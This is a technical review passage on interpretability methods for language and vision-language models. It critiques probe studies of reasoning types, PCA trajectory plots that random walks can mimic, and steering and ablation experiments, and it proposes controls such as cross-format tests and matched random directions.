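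These checks don't test an obvious alternative, that r separates questions with numbers from questions without them. Two of the reasoning sets consist of arithmetic. For the third, GPT-4o's instructions were to add 0.5 if a question contains numerical values, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for unit conversions, so a question with one number and one calculation would score 0.8. One worked example in the instructions is a legal question described as needing several steps of reasoning. It scores 0.35 because it belongs to the humanities, and so counts as memory.

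The correlation of 0.84 would be high on either interpretation, since questions with numbers tend to get higher ratings. A better test would add logic puzzles without numbers and recall questions with numbers, such as the year of a treaty or the boiling point of a metal.

Hong and colleagues also changed the hidden states while the models ran. They added a multiple of r for reasoning questions and subtracted a multiple of r for memory questions, tuning its size on separate validation questions. Across the 24 combinations of model and question set, accuracy rose by 0 to 15.5 percentage points, with a median of 2.2. The large gains suggest that the direction matters for some answers. But they didn't compare r with random directions, and tuning could produce some of the small gains with almost any direction. The result also doesn't settle what to call r, because pushing the hidden states towards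 "this is a calculation" could help on most of these reasoning questions too.

One comparison does favour their interpretation. GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers and details in GSM8K problems, so a model can't rely on having memorised the originals. Pushing the states away from the reasoning side hurt accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Both sets are full of numbers, so a direction that only detected numbers wouldn't obviously cause this difference. But accuracy on the altered problems might fall more under any disturbance, which pushing the states in a random direction would have shown.

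Hong and colleagues also collected 184 questions that Llama-3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along r contradicted GPT-4o's rating. Shifting the hidden states to the side that matched the rating raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. This result is much weaker than it looks, because accuracy could only go up from zero and guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would already give about 10%.

### Three benchmarks and a perfect probe

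A direct attack on this style of evidence comes from Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*. They started from the classical division of reasoning into deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation). They gave Qwen3-14B 750 tasks, 250 of each type:

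- deduction: LogiQA 2.0, logic questions about a passage, with four options
- induction: ARC-Challenge, school science questions with four options
- abduction: αNLI, a choice between two hypotheses that might explain a pair of observations

At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the type from the hidden state of the last prompt token. The probe at layer 32 of 40 was right for every task, and a UMAP plot of that layer showed three clean clusters.

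The probe did little better than chance in the early layers, but this does not show that it picked up something deeper than surface features such as layout. Every prompt ended with the same words, so the last token started from the same vector in all 750 tasks and could differ only once attention had brought in information from earlier positions. Even a difference in layout would therefore appear gradually at this token.

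Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of format. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, to predict each hidden state from the task's benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation is "entirely" due to format.

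### Why the control cannot separate format from reasoning

The drop to chance would have occurred whatever the probe had detected. Every LogiQA task in the study counts as deduction, every ARC task as induction and every αNLI task as abduction, so the benchmark and the type of reasoning divide the tasks in exactly the same way. Write the average hidden state of group k as

μₖ = m + formatₖ + typeₖ

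where m is the overall average, formatₖ is the shift due to the benchmark's layout, vocabulary and subject, and typeₖ is any shift due to the type of reasoning. Ordinary regression on the benchmark's name predicts μₖ for every task in the group, which leaves h − μₖ. The average of what is left is zero in every group. (Ridge regression shrinks the prediction a little, which hardly matters with 250 tasks per group.)

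*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept from a model's hidden states, proves that if all groups have the same average, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than one that gives every input the same answer. With three groups of equal size, that means an accuracy of one third.

| What actually separates the groups | Probe before removal | Probe after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 100% | 33% |
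| Type of reasoning only | 100% | 33% |
| Both | 100% | 33% |

All three rows predict the same results, so the results don't favor any one of them. The same procedure could falsely appear to show that a model cannot tell cats from dogs. If all the cat pictures came from one collection and all the dog pictures from another, regressing out the collection would reduce a linear probe for the animal to chance accuracy.

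Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge under limitations that including the benchmark's name may remove genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, which would be less drastic but wouldn't settle the question either. Their probe was still nearly perfect when they compared only LogiQA with ARC, which both have four options, so those two benchmarks must differ in some other way. Response length is also a poor control because it may result from the reasoning. If deduction takes more steps, removing length removes part of what the researcher wants to find.

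One of the supporting figures looks wrong. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options identifies the reasoning type 33.3% of the time. It should be able to reach 66.7% by assigning every two-option task to abduction and every four-option task to one of the other types.

Their criticism of earlier probing studies still holds. When each type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, 100% accuracy is no evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning, because any consistent difference between the benchmarks would produce it. Format probably explains most of that accuracy. Devbunova's first probe, which had learned layout instead of purpose, labelled none of the informal test prompts as tests, though this doesn't show that format explains everything here.

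### The evidence from written answers and steering

Sahoo and colleagues report two other results that don't depend on the regression. In the first, they wrote a description of each type of reasoning and matched each of the model's written solutions to the most similar one. The matched type was the one the benchmark intended 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They take this to mean that the model uses much the same strategy throughout.

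If all 750 solutions went into this figure, chance alone would move it by only about 1.7 points either way, so 42.5% is well above chance. The result might reflect a real difference in strategy, or just vocabulary that the solutions share with the descriptions. The measure is also crude, because it compares last-layer hidden states of whole solutions with those of short descriptions. A low score may only mean that the measure is insensitive to differences in strategy.

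The other result comes from steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states while the model writes. The researchers used the difference between the averages of two types and applied it to tasks that the model had got wrong. Afterwards, it solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did as well or better, which gives

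p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

The experiment used at most 15 tasks, so 40% is at most six tasks, and the advantage over random directions is about one task. With only 20 random directions, p could not have been lower than 1/21, or 0.048, even if the chosen direction had beaten all of them. A test this small could detect only a very large effect. Steering gave no sign of a link between the clusters and the model's reasoning, but it did not rule one out.

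### Several types in one format, several formats for one type

In the formula for μₖ, three benchmarks provide two differences between averages, but there are four unknown differences, two due to format and two due to type. No analysis of the hidden states can recover all four from the two differences between averages. A researcher can separate the effects by collecting data in which every type of reasoning appears in every format, then averaging over formats to find the effect of type and over types to find the effect of format.

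This needs problems that differ in type but hardly in anything else. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a good model, with 216 abductive problems and 216 corresponding deductive ones built from the same few sentence forms. An example in this style is:

- deduction: All swans are white. These birds are swans. So these birds are white.
- abduction: All swans are white. These birds are white. So these birds are swans.

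Both versions contain the same statements in a different order. The abductive conclusion doesn't have to be true, but it would explain the observation. Induction is harder to match because its conclusion is a general rule, which needs different wording.

A small study could use 100 sets of terms, such as "birds, swans, white". Each set would appear in both a deduction and an abduction, so that the type of reasoning can't be inferred from the topic. Each problem would appear in four formats: plain sentences, a four-option question, a conversation between two people, and an image of the plain sentences. This makes 800 prompts, about as many as Sahoo and colleagues used. Any shared instruction must be neutral, such as "Is the last statement a reasonable conclusion?", because asking for "the best explanation" only in the abductive problems would bring the confound back.

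The researcher trains a probe to tell deduction from abduction in three of the formats and tests it on the fourth, then repeats this, leaving out each format in turn. Neuroscientists have long used this kind of test on brain activity, as Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) describe in *Multivariate cross-classification*. It is stricter than ordinary cross-validation. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains that ordinary cross-validation holds back some trials from every condition, so the classifier trains on all of them, whereas here it is tested on a condition it has not seen. Devbunova's second probe, for example, did well on the four combinations it had trained on, but it is unknown how it would do on a fifth.

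| Accuracy in the training formats (new problems) | Accuracy in the left-out format | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The hidden states distinguish the types in a similar way across formats |
| High | About 50% | They distinguish the types, but differently in each format |
| About 50% | About 50% | No linear difference between the types at this layer |

With 200 prompts in the left-out format, chance alone would rarely produce an accuracy above about 57%. Leaving out the printed images is the most interesting case for a multimodal model, because it tests whether a difference learned from text also applies to pictures.

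### Errors the crossed design can still make

A probe can fail in a new format even when the model distinguishes the types in the same way. Suppose the two types lie 4 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, and the new format moves all the dots 4 standard deviations to one side. Nearly every prompt then falls on the same side of the probe's boundary, and accuracy drops from 98% to 51%. Subtracting each format's average first removes this problem, provided both types are equally common in every format.

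Passing the left-out test can also mislead. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* applied the test to brain scans and confirmed its prediction that the test produces false positives when researchers treat any result above chance as proof of a shared representation. For example, suppose two types are again 4 standard deviations apart, but the direction separating them differs by 60 degrees between the old format and the new one. Along the probe's direction, the types are then only half as far apart in the new format, since cos 60° = 0.5, but the probe still gets 84% right. Comparing accuracy in the new format with the accuracy of a probe trained there is therefore more informative than comparing it with chance.

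Testing across formats also does not remove differences that accompany a type of reasoning in every format. If abduction is always harder for the model, for example, the probe may be detecting difficulty rather than abduction. Comparing only problems the model answered correctly in both versions helps somewhat, but the model's confidence can still vary among correct answers.

The exact wording of the prompts matters too. Two published studies disagree about whether larger models are more aware of being evaluated, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reproduced both results by changing only the prompts used to build the direction. It recommends using many prompts, reporting the score for each, and including a control direction that carries no information about the property in question. In the study of swans and other terms, that would mean using several wordings per format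 and building the control direction from two arbitrary wordings of the same problems.

A partial version of the crossed design already exists. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used 25 tasks from six types of reasoning, so most types include several tasks. They took hidden states from a model's step-by-step solution and copied them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which states would lead to the correct answer, and tested each probe on the other tasks.

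AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes had an average AUROC of 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of different types. In Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 0.67 and 0.62. These results suggest that successful states have something in common across tasks, and slightly more when the tasks involve the same type of reasoning.

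Format could explain the slight advantage within types. Some tasks of the same type are near-duplicates, such as logic puzzles with three, five and seven objects, but these account for only 12 of the 92 same-type pairs and probably explain no more than a third of the difference in Llama. Answer format is a bigger problem. Answers are numbers, letters, or a choice between two words such as "yes" and "no". Based on the task list, 74% of same-type pairs share an answer format, compared with 41% of different-type pairs. The three arithmetic tasks are also the only ones with numerical answers. Probes transferred poorly between arithmetic and other types, which Mehrafarin and Konstas attribute to the multi-step computation in arithmetic, but the answer format could be responsible. Comparing only pairs with the same answer format would test whether format explains the within-type advantage, without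 running the models again.

### From the kind of problem to the kind of reasoning

A probe that succeeds in every held-out format has detected the kind of problem. The model may still solve both kinds in the same way, just as a person can tell French from English but count the words in both by the same method. To support a claim about reasoning, a researcher has to connect the hidden states with something the model does.

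Syllogisms make this possible because a model that judges every problem by deductive standards makes a recognisable mistake. It rejects the conclusion that the white birds are swans because other birds can be white too. The researcher can separate the abductive problems where the model rejected a good explanation from those where it accepted one. If the first group lies closer to the deductive problems, its position is related to how the model judged the problems as well as to the researcher's label.

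As in the moral dilemma plot, this comparison could measure the difference between "yes" and "no". Half of the prompts should therefore ask whether the conclusion is unreasonable, so that each answer means acceptance in one half and rejection in the other.

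## Reading paths as steps of reasoning

A plot can also show one input as several dots, one for each stage of the model's computation, joined in order. The path may seem to show the model moving towards its answer, but PCA can produce smooth, orderly curves even from random data. A path therefore needs its own controls before anyone reads a bend as a change of strategy or a cluster at the end as a decision.

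### How to build a path

A path across layers connects the hidden states of one token, or one pooled vector, from the first layer to the last. A path across tokens connects the states at one layer as the model writes its answer. Some models reason in vectors instead of words by feeding a hidden state back in as the next input. A path can also connect these vectors, which are called latent steps.

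The usual method is to stack all N × T vectors, from N problems with T points each, in one matrix, fit PCA once and connect each problem's points into a path. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) did this for Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, in *Transformer Dynamics*. For each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they recorded the last token's hidden state before every attention block and every feed-forward block, which gave 64 points per passage. Their plot shows the 1,000 paths and the average path. The steps between points were longest in the last third of the layers. Long steps contribute most to the variance, so late layers influence the axes more than early ones.

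### What averaging does to a path

Averaging paths over problems keeps only what the paths have in common, and it can show a process that happens in none of them. Suppose each problem's path has six points and jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step, with a fifth of the paths jumping at each of the five steps. The average path is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, which looks like gradual reasoning even though every individual path changes abruptly.

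Averaging over tokens smooths a path in a different way. With a sliding window of ten tokens, neighbouring points share nine of them, so the path is smooth even if the tokens' states are unrelated. A running average over all the tokens so far appears to settle down. If m is the average of the first t states, the next state h moves it by

(h − m) / (t + 1)

so the 100th token moves the average only a tenth as far as the 10th token does, if both lie equally far from it. The path slows down whether or not the model is approaching an answer. Answers also differ in length, and an average at token 300 includes only the problems with answers that long, which are probably the harder ones.

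Small delays cause another distortion, which *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes for recordings of brain cells. Applied to hidden states, the argument starts from a single signal z(t) that reaches each dimension i at a slightly different time:

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The second term follows the signal's rate of change, z′. If z rises once, PCA can therefore produce one component that rises and another that peaks in the middle and falls back, so the path bends even though only z has changed.

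### How PCA turns a random walk into a smooth curve

A random walk adds an independent random step to the previous position:

x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t)

Each layer adds a vector to the previous hidden state, so a random walk is a natural null hypothesis for a path across layers. It shows what the plot would look like if the steps were independent.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that the PCA plot of a random walk in many dimensions is a smooth curve. This is because random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the points at steps s and t is then close to |t − s| times the squared length of one step. A PCA plot depends only on the distances between points, so all such walks produce nearly the same plot, apart from mirror images.

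For a long walk of n steps, the coordinate on component k at step t is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

The variance along component k is therefore proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, its share of the total is

6 / (π²k²)

This gives 60.8% for PC1 and 15.2% for PC2, or 76.0% together. PC1 moves steadily from one end to the other, so it tracks the step number. PC2 starts at one extreme, reaches the other halfway through and returns. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola.

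The proof assumes many steps and far more dimensions than steps. For short walks, the same approach gives each component's exact share of the variance if the steps have equal length and are exactly perpendicular. For n points, the variance along component k is proportional to 1/sin²(πk/2n).

| Points in the path | PC1 | PC2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 17.1% | 81.1% |
| 33 (embeddings and 32 layers) | 60.9% | 15.3% | 76.2% |
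| Very many | 60.8% | 15.2% | 76.0% |

A two-dimensional plot that explains three quarters of a path's variance is therefore not evidence that the model's computation is simple. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* describes how people read such plots of layers as showing two behaviours, one that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers. A random walk produces the same two patterns. Many smooth signals do too, as Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on similar errors in neuroscience.

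It is also wrong to infer that a path made no progress because it looks like a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of an image classifier during training. The path of the weights closely resembled a random walk with drift, meaning a constant push in one direction, yet the trained classifier was right 71% of the time. In a walk with drift, PC1 follows the push and the later components behave as they do without it. A strong pull back towards a centre instead spreads the variance almost evenly over the components.

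Some patterns don't fit the random-walk account. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, note that the artefact can be recognised because each component oscillates at its own frequency and slower oscillations explain more variance. They trained a network to predict properties of atomic nuclei and plotted its vectors for proton numbers. The plot separated even numbers from odd ones, which a smooth artefact would not do.

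### Visual reasoning in five vectors

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce five latent tokens before answering a question about an image. During training, they used marked regions and short descriptions to teach the model which evidence these tokens should hold. The model scored 83.75% on V*, a visual search benchmark, compared with 76.65% for the original model and 78.25% for a version trained on the same data to reason in words.

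To trace the reasoning, Cui and colleagues recorded the last layer's hidden states, first at the latent tokens and then at the answer tokens. They fitted one PCA jointly to these states, the original model's states and the vectors of the whole vocabulary. In the plot, the latent states of two earlier methods, LVR and Monet, lie apart from the original model's states, and their paths nearly coincide across problems. Successful paths tend to stay connected to the region of the original model and the vocabulary, while failed paths more often remain in a separate region. Cui and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning works better when it stays compatible with what the model had already learned.

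Other results agree with the near-identical paths in the plot. Latent tokens were more similar to one another in LVR and Monet than in the new model, both across problems and within a single problem. Cui and colleagues also retrained their model without the mask that stops answer tokens from attending directly to the image and question. Accuracy fell more than with any other change they tested, and the latent tokens became much more alike.

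Only the plot supports the claim about failed paths. The text gives no explained variance for the two components, no count of failed and successful paths in each region, and no comparison with a random walk. The end of each path is also hard to interpret. Answer tokens are ordinary words, so the hidden states may return towards the original model's region at that point whether the answer is right or wrong. The vocabulary may also dominate the axes, since its roughly 150,000 entries could easily outnumber the hidden states.

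A path can show steps of reasoning only if the answer depends on it. In LVR and Monet, the answer tokens attended little to the latent tokens and mostly to the image and the question. Cui and colleagues also cite *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, but Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that latent tokens had limited influence on final answers. For such models, even a path with a clear shape may describe vectors that hardly affect the answer.

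### Arithmetic in six latent steps

*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) studied two methods, COCONUT and CODI, in versions of GPT-2 small, a text-only model with 124 million parameters. COCONUT gradually replaces written reasoning steps with vectors during training, and CODI trains the model to imitate a version that writes out its reasoning. Both used six latent steps for each of the 8,792 problems in GSM8K.

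In the PCA plots, the main components vary with the step number. For COCONUT, the first two steps lie below −10 on PC2 and the last two lie above 0. CODI's steps separate along PC1, with early steps below −30 and late ones above 30. In COCONUT, the average paths for right and wrong answers nearly coincide, and Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that PCA cannot separate right answers from wrong ones in that model.

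The random-walk artefact alone doesn't explain the order of the steps. If each problem followed its own independent random walk, the paths would go in different directions and cancel out in the average, so the model must make some of the same moves on every problem. But those moves could simply track the step number. The plot would show the same order if the model added one fixed vector at step 1 and another at step 2, regardless of the question, so it isn't enough evidence to call the component a "reasoning phase".

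Nor does the overlap between right and wrong answers rule out a difference in directions that the plot leaves out.

Duraipandian and colleagues computed their numerical measures in the full space, which avoids the distortions of the plot. One is the cosine between consecutive steps. With Δ(t) = z(t+1) − z(t), where z(t) is the state at latent step t, it is

C(t) = cos(Δ(t), Δ(t−1))

They interpret negative values, which predominate in CODI, as reversals of direction. A high-dimensional random walk gives a value near 0, but unrelated states give −0.5, because the middle state is added in one difference and subtracted in the other. A negative value can therefore mean that successive states are largely unrelated, and is not by itself evidence that the model is reconsidering.

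Duraipandian and colleagues also use a measure they call Lyapunov sensitivity, which is the logarithm of the ratio of one step's length to the previous step's. From it they describe CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system. But instability means that nearby paths move apart, and this measure is calculated from only one path, so a step twice as long as the last scores 0.69 whether or not neighbouring paths separate. They call the measure a surrogate and say that linking it to exploration in reasoning would need causal tests.

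They also ran a more direct test by adding noise to the inputs of later versions of both models, trained with extra supervision. At the two lower noise levels, the paths moved further on problems the model got wrong. This is the study's best evidence that paths are related to correctness, although hard problems might cause both wrong answers and unstable paths.

The evidence on path length is contradictory. According to the discussion, shorter paths lead to correct answers in CODI, but the appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both methods. The paper describes the dynamics as "structured, non-random" but does not compare them with a random walk.

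### A loop that explains 77% of the variance

Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) plotted the path of the hidden state in a small maze-solving network, which repeatedly applies the same block to that state (*Invariant-Measure Reasoners*). The network is not a language model, but the plot was made with unusual care. For one maze, they fitted PCA to 513 states, and the first two components explained 77.0% of the variance. The path forms a loop, and the network's proposed route through the maze alternates between right and wrong.

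A random walk of the same length would give 76.0%, so we can learn almost nothing about the network from the percentage. The loop is more informative, because a random walk follows its parabola once and doesn't loop back.

Inui and colleagues also coloured the background of the plot to show where the network's answer would be right. They turned each position in the plane back into a full hidden state, with all the other components fixed at their average, and computed the answer. They warn that the omitted components can change the answer at the same position, so they computed the answers at the 513 actual states too. Those answers also alternated between right and wrong.

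A path's shape has no fixed meaning, because a path that keeps moving can accompany failure in one network and success in another, depending on how the output stage uses the states. Inui and colleagues counted a path as settled if, in each of the last 64 updates, the largest change in any number was less than 5% of the largest number in the state. The original maze network gave the right route throughout those updates for 98.5% of settled paths and 16.3% of the others. When they retrained only the output stage to predict from an average over the whole path, the hidden states followed exactly the same paths, but the figure for unsettled paths rose to 51.7%. In one set of networks trained from scratch to use such averages, about half of the paths never settled, and 97.5% of those gave a consistently right answer.

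### Controls for a path

The most useful control is a random walk with the same step sizes as the real path. One simple way to make it is to multiply each real step by +1 or −1 at random and add the steps up again. This keeps each step's length and the line it lies on, but removes any consistent direction. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure, including the averaging and the PCA, perhaps 1,000 times. In each repetition, all problems should get the same random signs if the claim is about the shape of the average path, but each problem needs its own signs if the claim is that problems follow a common path at all.

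The comparison needs a number as well as a picture. One option is straightness, the distance from start to end divided by the total length of the path. A straight line scores 1. A random walk of m equal, perpendicular steps scores

√m / m = 1/√m

which is 0.18 for the 32 updates in a 32-layer model and 0.45 for the five moves between six latent steps. A six-point path with a straightness of 0.45 is therefore no straighter than chance.

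Shuffling the order of the points is a weaker control, because neighbouring points are similar in any gradual process and shuffling destroys that similarity. Fernando and Guitchounts used this control when testing for rotation. For each of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama's hidden state, they plotted the value at each of the 64 points against its slope and counted the path's full turns. The average was 10.74 turns, compared with about zero after shuffling, which they interpret as evidence of unstable periodic orbits.

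The rotation is real, but a random walk has just as much of it. Paths in this kind of plot tend to turn clockwise whatever the data, because the value rises when the slope is positive and falls when it is negative. If the steps are independent and normally distributed, and the slope at each point is calculated from its two neighbours, the average turn is π/(2√2) radians, or about 64 degrees. A path of 64 points has 62 turns, which add up to about 11 full circles.

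Shuffling a path's steps is more informative than shuffling its points. It keeps the path's start and end and the length of every step, and changes only the order of the steps. If a path supposedly shows retrieval followed by integration, some measure of that sequence should change when the steps are shuffled.

One can check what the plot seems to show by measuring distances in the full space. To test whether failed paths stay away from the original model's region, one could measure the distance from each latent state to the nearest of the original model's states, then compare these distances between problems answered correctly and incorrectly. If two points on a path look close in the plot, their distance in the full space shows whether the model has returned to an earlier state or the points are close only in the projection.

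The strictest test is to predict correctness on problems left out of the analysis. A researcher fits the PCA and a classifier on half of the problems, then uses the paths from the other half to predict which answers will be right. All the points from one problem must stay in the same half, because they resemble one another. The researcher also needs baselines, such as predictions from the length of the question, the first state alone and the last state alone. If the first state predicts correctness as well as the whole path does, the classifier may only be detecting that the problem is hard, before any of the supposed reasoning has happened. Neither Cui and colleagues nor Duraipandian and colleagues report such a test. Inui and colleagues come closest, because their rule for calling a path settled does not depend on whether the answer is right.

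Comparing a text path with an image path of the same scene also requires mismatched pairs, in which the text and image come from different scenes, because the layers may add a similar vector to every input. At each layer, the researcher can compute the cosine between the text step and the image step, then subtract the average cosine for mismatched pairs.

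## Testing a direction by changing it

To test whether a model uses a difference or property found in its hidden states, researchers change those states while the model runs and check whether its answers change. This test is needed because a plot can show only that hidden states for text and images differ, and a probe can show only that some property is readable from them.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

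Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, x and y, which are both positive for cats and both negative for dogs. If the later layers depend only on x, a probe trained on y will always be right, but setting y to zero won't change any answers. Now suppose the later layers add x and y and answer "cat" if the sum is positive. Setting either number to zero still doesn't change any answers, although the model uses both. A change in the answers is therefore evidence that the model uses a direction, but the absence of a change is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

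In real models, how well a direction separates inputs can differ greatly from how much the model relies on it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* tests whether two kinds of text question given to Qwen3-VL-8B, one about following a route and one about logic, can be told apart by the hidden state's position along a single direction at layer 8. Random directions classified 82.5% of the questions correctly on average, probably because the two kinds use such different words. The direction that separates text from images classified only 54.0% correctly, barely better than guessing. Yet removing that direction at layer 8 lowered the model's accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 82.2% to 6.5%.

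A probe can also predict an answer that the model has not computed. In the same study, probes predicted whether a described route ends ahead of its start or behind it with 83–90% accuracy across ten models, where always giving the more common answer would score 67%. In most models, the probes did best at the embedding layer, before the model could have computed where the route ends, so their accuracy probably came from something about the wording.

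### Removing, adding and copying

To remove a direction v of length 1, a researcher replaces each hidden state h with

h − a(hᵀv)v

where hᵀv is the state's coordinate along v and a sets how much of it to remove. In the four-point example, the text about a cat is at (5, 1) and the picture of a cat at (−5, 1). With v = (1, 0) and a = 1, both move to (0, 1). With a = 0.5, the text moves only to (2.5, 1). This operation is called ablation, and every later layer then works with the changed states.

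Ablation sets the coordinate to zero, which may be an unusual value for the model. If every state has a coordinate near 50 along v, removing it shifts all the states by about 50 and may do damage for that reason alone. Replacing the coordinate with its average avoids this:

h − ((h − μ)ᵀv)v

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state h, giving h + βv. The colour experiment in the Semantic Hub study used steering. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, computed such directions from 100 pairs of images in which only one image of each pair shows a given concept. They averaged the difference between the last token's hidden states across the pairs, then added this average while six models described other images. At the best layer, the model named the added concept 75% of the time for emotions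 and 59% for objects, but only about 25% for visual styles and abstract concepts such as justice.

This shows that the directions can make a model write a word, but not that the model relies on them when it processes an image of what the word names. The size of the internal effect also predicted the model's output poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, Deng and colleagues' internal measure, "logit boost", was about 10¹⁵ times larger for objects than for emotions, yet the model named the added emotion 90% of the time and the added object only 60%.

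Activation patching replaces h with a state h′ from another run. It is also possible to copy only the coordinate along v:

h + (h′ᵀv − hᵀv)v

Juan and colleagues copied values along 22 directions at once in their arithmetic experiment. Copying has the advantage of using values the model really produces, though they may not fit the rest of the state.

### Random directions and control tasks

Any change to the hidden states can disrupt a model, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the chosen direction matters. The usual control is to repeat the intervention with random directions and compare the effects. Sahoo and colleagues' steering between types of reasoning failed this test. A direction that is no more effective than a random one still has a 1 in N + 1 chance of beating all N random directions, which is about 1% with 100 random directions and 17% with five.

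Giving the random directions the same length as v is not enough. In d dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for only 1/d of a state's squared length. For a state of length 100 in 4,096 dimensions, removing a random direction therefore takes away a vector of length

100 / √4096 ≈ 1.6

If the tested direction accounts for half of the hidden state's squared length, removing it takes away a vector about 71% as long as the state. Removing a random direction would then look harmless because it barely changes the state. A fairer control rescales each random change to the same size as the change made by removing the tested direction.

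Researchers also need control tasks, which should not depend on the direction, to find out whether the intervention damages the model in general. A simple summary is

selectivity = change on control tasks − change on target tasks

which is positive if the target tasks suffer more. But a control task on which the model already scores close to zero has little to lose, and selectivity can also be positive because the control tasks improved. It is therefore best to report both changes.

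### Two plots that agree with an intervention

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) provide an early example of a plot with a matching intervention in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*. They gave models five examples of a task, such as "Greece" followed by "Athens", without naming the task. The countries were words in some prompts and pictures in others. They recorded the hidden state at the last colon, just before the answer. In a t-SNE plot of a middle layer of Idefics2, these states grouped by task, with text and image examples mixed together. The states of the text and image tokens in the examples did not group by task.

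They then copied the colon's state from a run with text examples into a run that contained only a picture. They chose the layer using separate validation questions. With the copied state, Idefics2 answered 51% of the questions correctly, averaged over six tasks, compared with 1% for the picture alone and 43% with image examples in the prompt. So a state formed from text can make the model carry out the same task on a picture. This doesn't show that the model normally works this way. With the same text examples in the prompt and no copied state, accuracy was only 18%, compared with 14% for always giving the most common answer from the examples.

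The intervention also showed that states can overlap in the t-SNE plot and still retain the task. States for "colour of this food" and "flavour of this food" overlapped, but copying the colour states produced the right colour 53% of the time, compared with 24% for the most common answer.

*Gaze Heads* reports a similar match in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The PCA plots described earlier separate the hidden states by comic panel most clearly at layer 23. To find out which layers matter, the researchers put a random letter on each panel and asked the model for the letter on a given panel. Half of the prompts began with an instruction to read the comic in reverse. At each layer, the researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states with and without this instruction. They then added that difference, one layer at a time, to runs without the instruction. The model switched to counting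 panels from the right only when they added it at layers 20 to 28, a range that includes layer 23.

The plot and the intervention agree on the layers but not on the directions. The plot shows six groups, one for each panel, while the intervention reverses the order of all the panels. The researchers built directions for all 720 possible orders in the same way, but only "reverse" steered the model strongly, at 91% compared with around 40% for the others. They conclude that the model must find an arbitrary panel by some other means.

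Their best candidate is a set of 100 attention heads, out of the model's 1,152, whose attention follows the panel in question. Each head is a separate unit within an attention layer that selects which positions to take information from. Forcing these 100 heads to attend to a chosen panel made the model describe it 83.1% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. Forcing random other heads from layers 20–35 gave 14.6%. The result for other heads depends on which ones are used. Random heads from the half of all heads that follow the panels least gave 38.6%, still far below 83.1%.

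The same procedure worked much less well in LLaVA-1.5-13B (39.0%) and LLaVA-NeXT-7B (35.3%). The researchers suggest this may be because their vision encoders were frozen during training. Many published projections come from LLaVA, so it is worth checking whether their explanations hold in other models.

### Removing the difference between text and images

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking* ablates the direction that often dominates these plots, the offset between text and images, to test whether training on images changes how a model reasons when there is no image. The text–image axis is this offset scaled to length 1.

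Chameleon-7B has one vocabulary for words and pieces of images, so the researchers computed a single axis from the averages of the text and image vectors in its token table and used it at every layer. For most of the other models, they computed a separate axis at each layer from the hidden states at text and image positions, using 50 or 64 examples. Some of the images were photographs, but most were random pixels or random image tokens.

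The ten configurations are two sizes of Chameleon, four versions of Qwen3-VL, and one each of Emu3, Liquid, BAGEL and Janus-Pro. The test questions contained only text. The main target task, "navigate", describes a series of steps and turns and asks whether they lead back to the start. The main control task asks for the value of logical expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not".

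Removing the axis at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on navigate by 27.6 points and raised it on the logical expressions by 5.6, a difference (selectivity) of 33.2 points. None of 101 random directions had as large an effect. Removing the axis at layer 20 barely changed accuracy on navigate.

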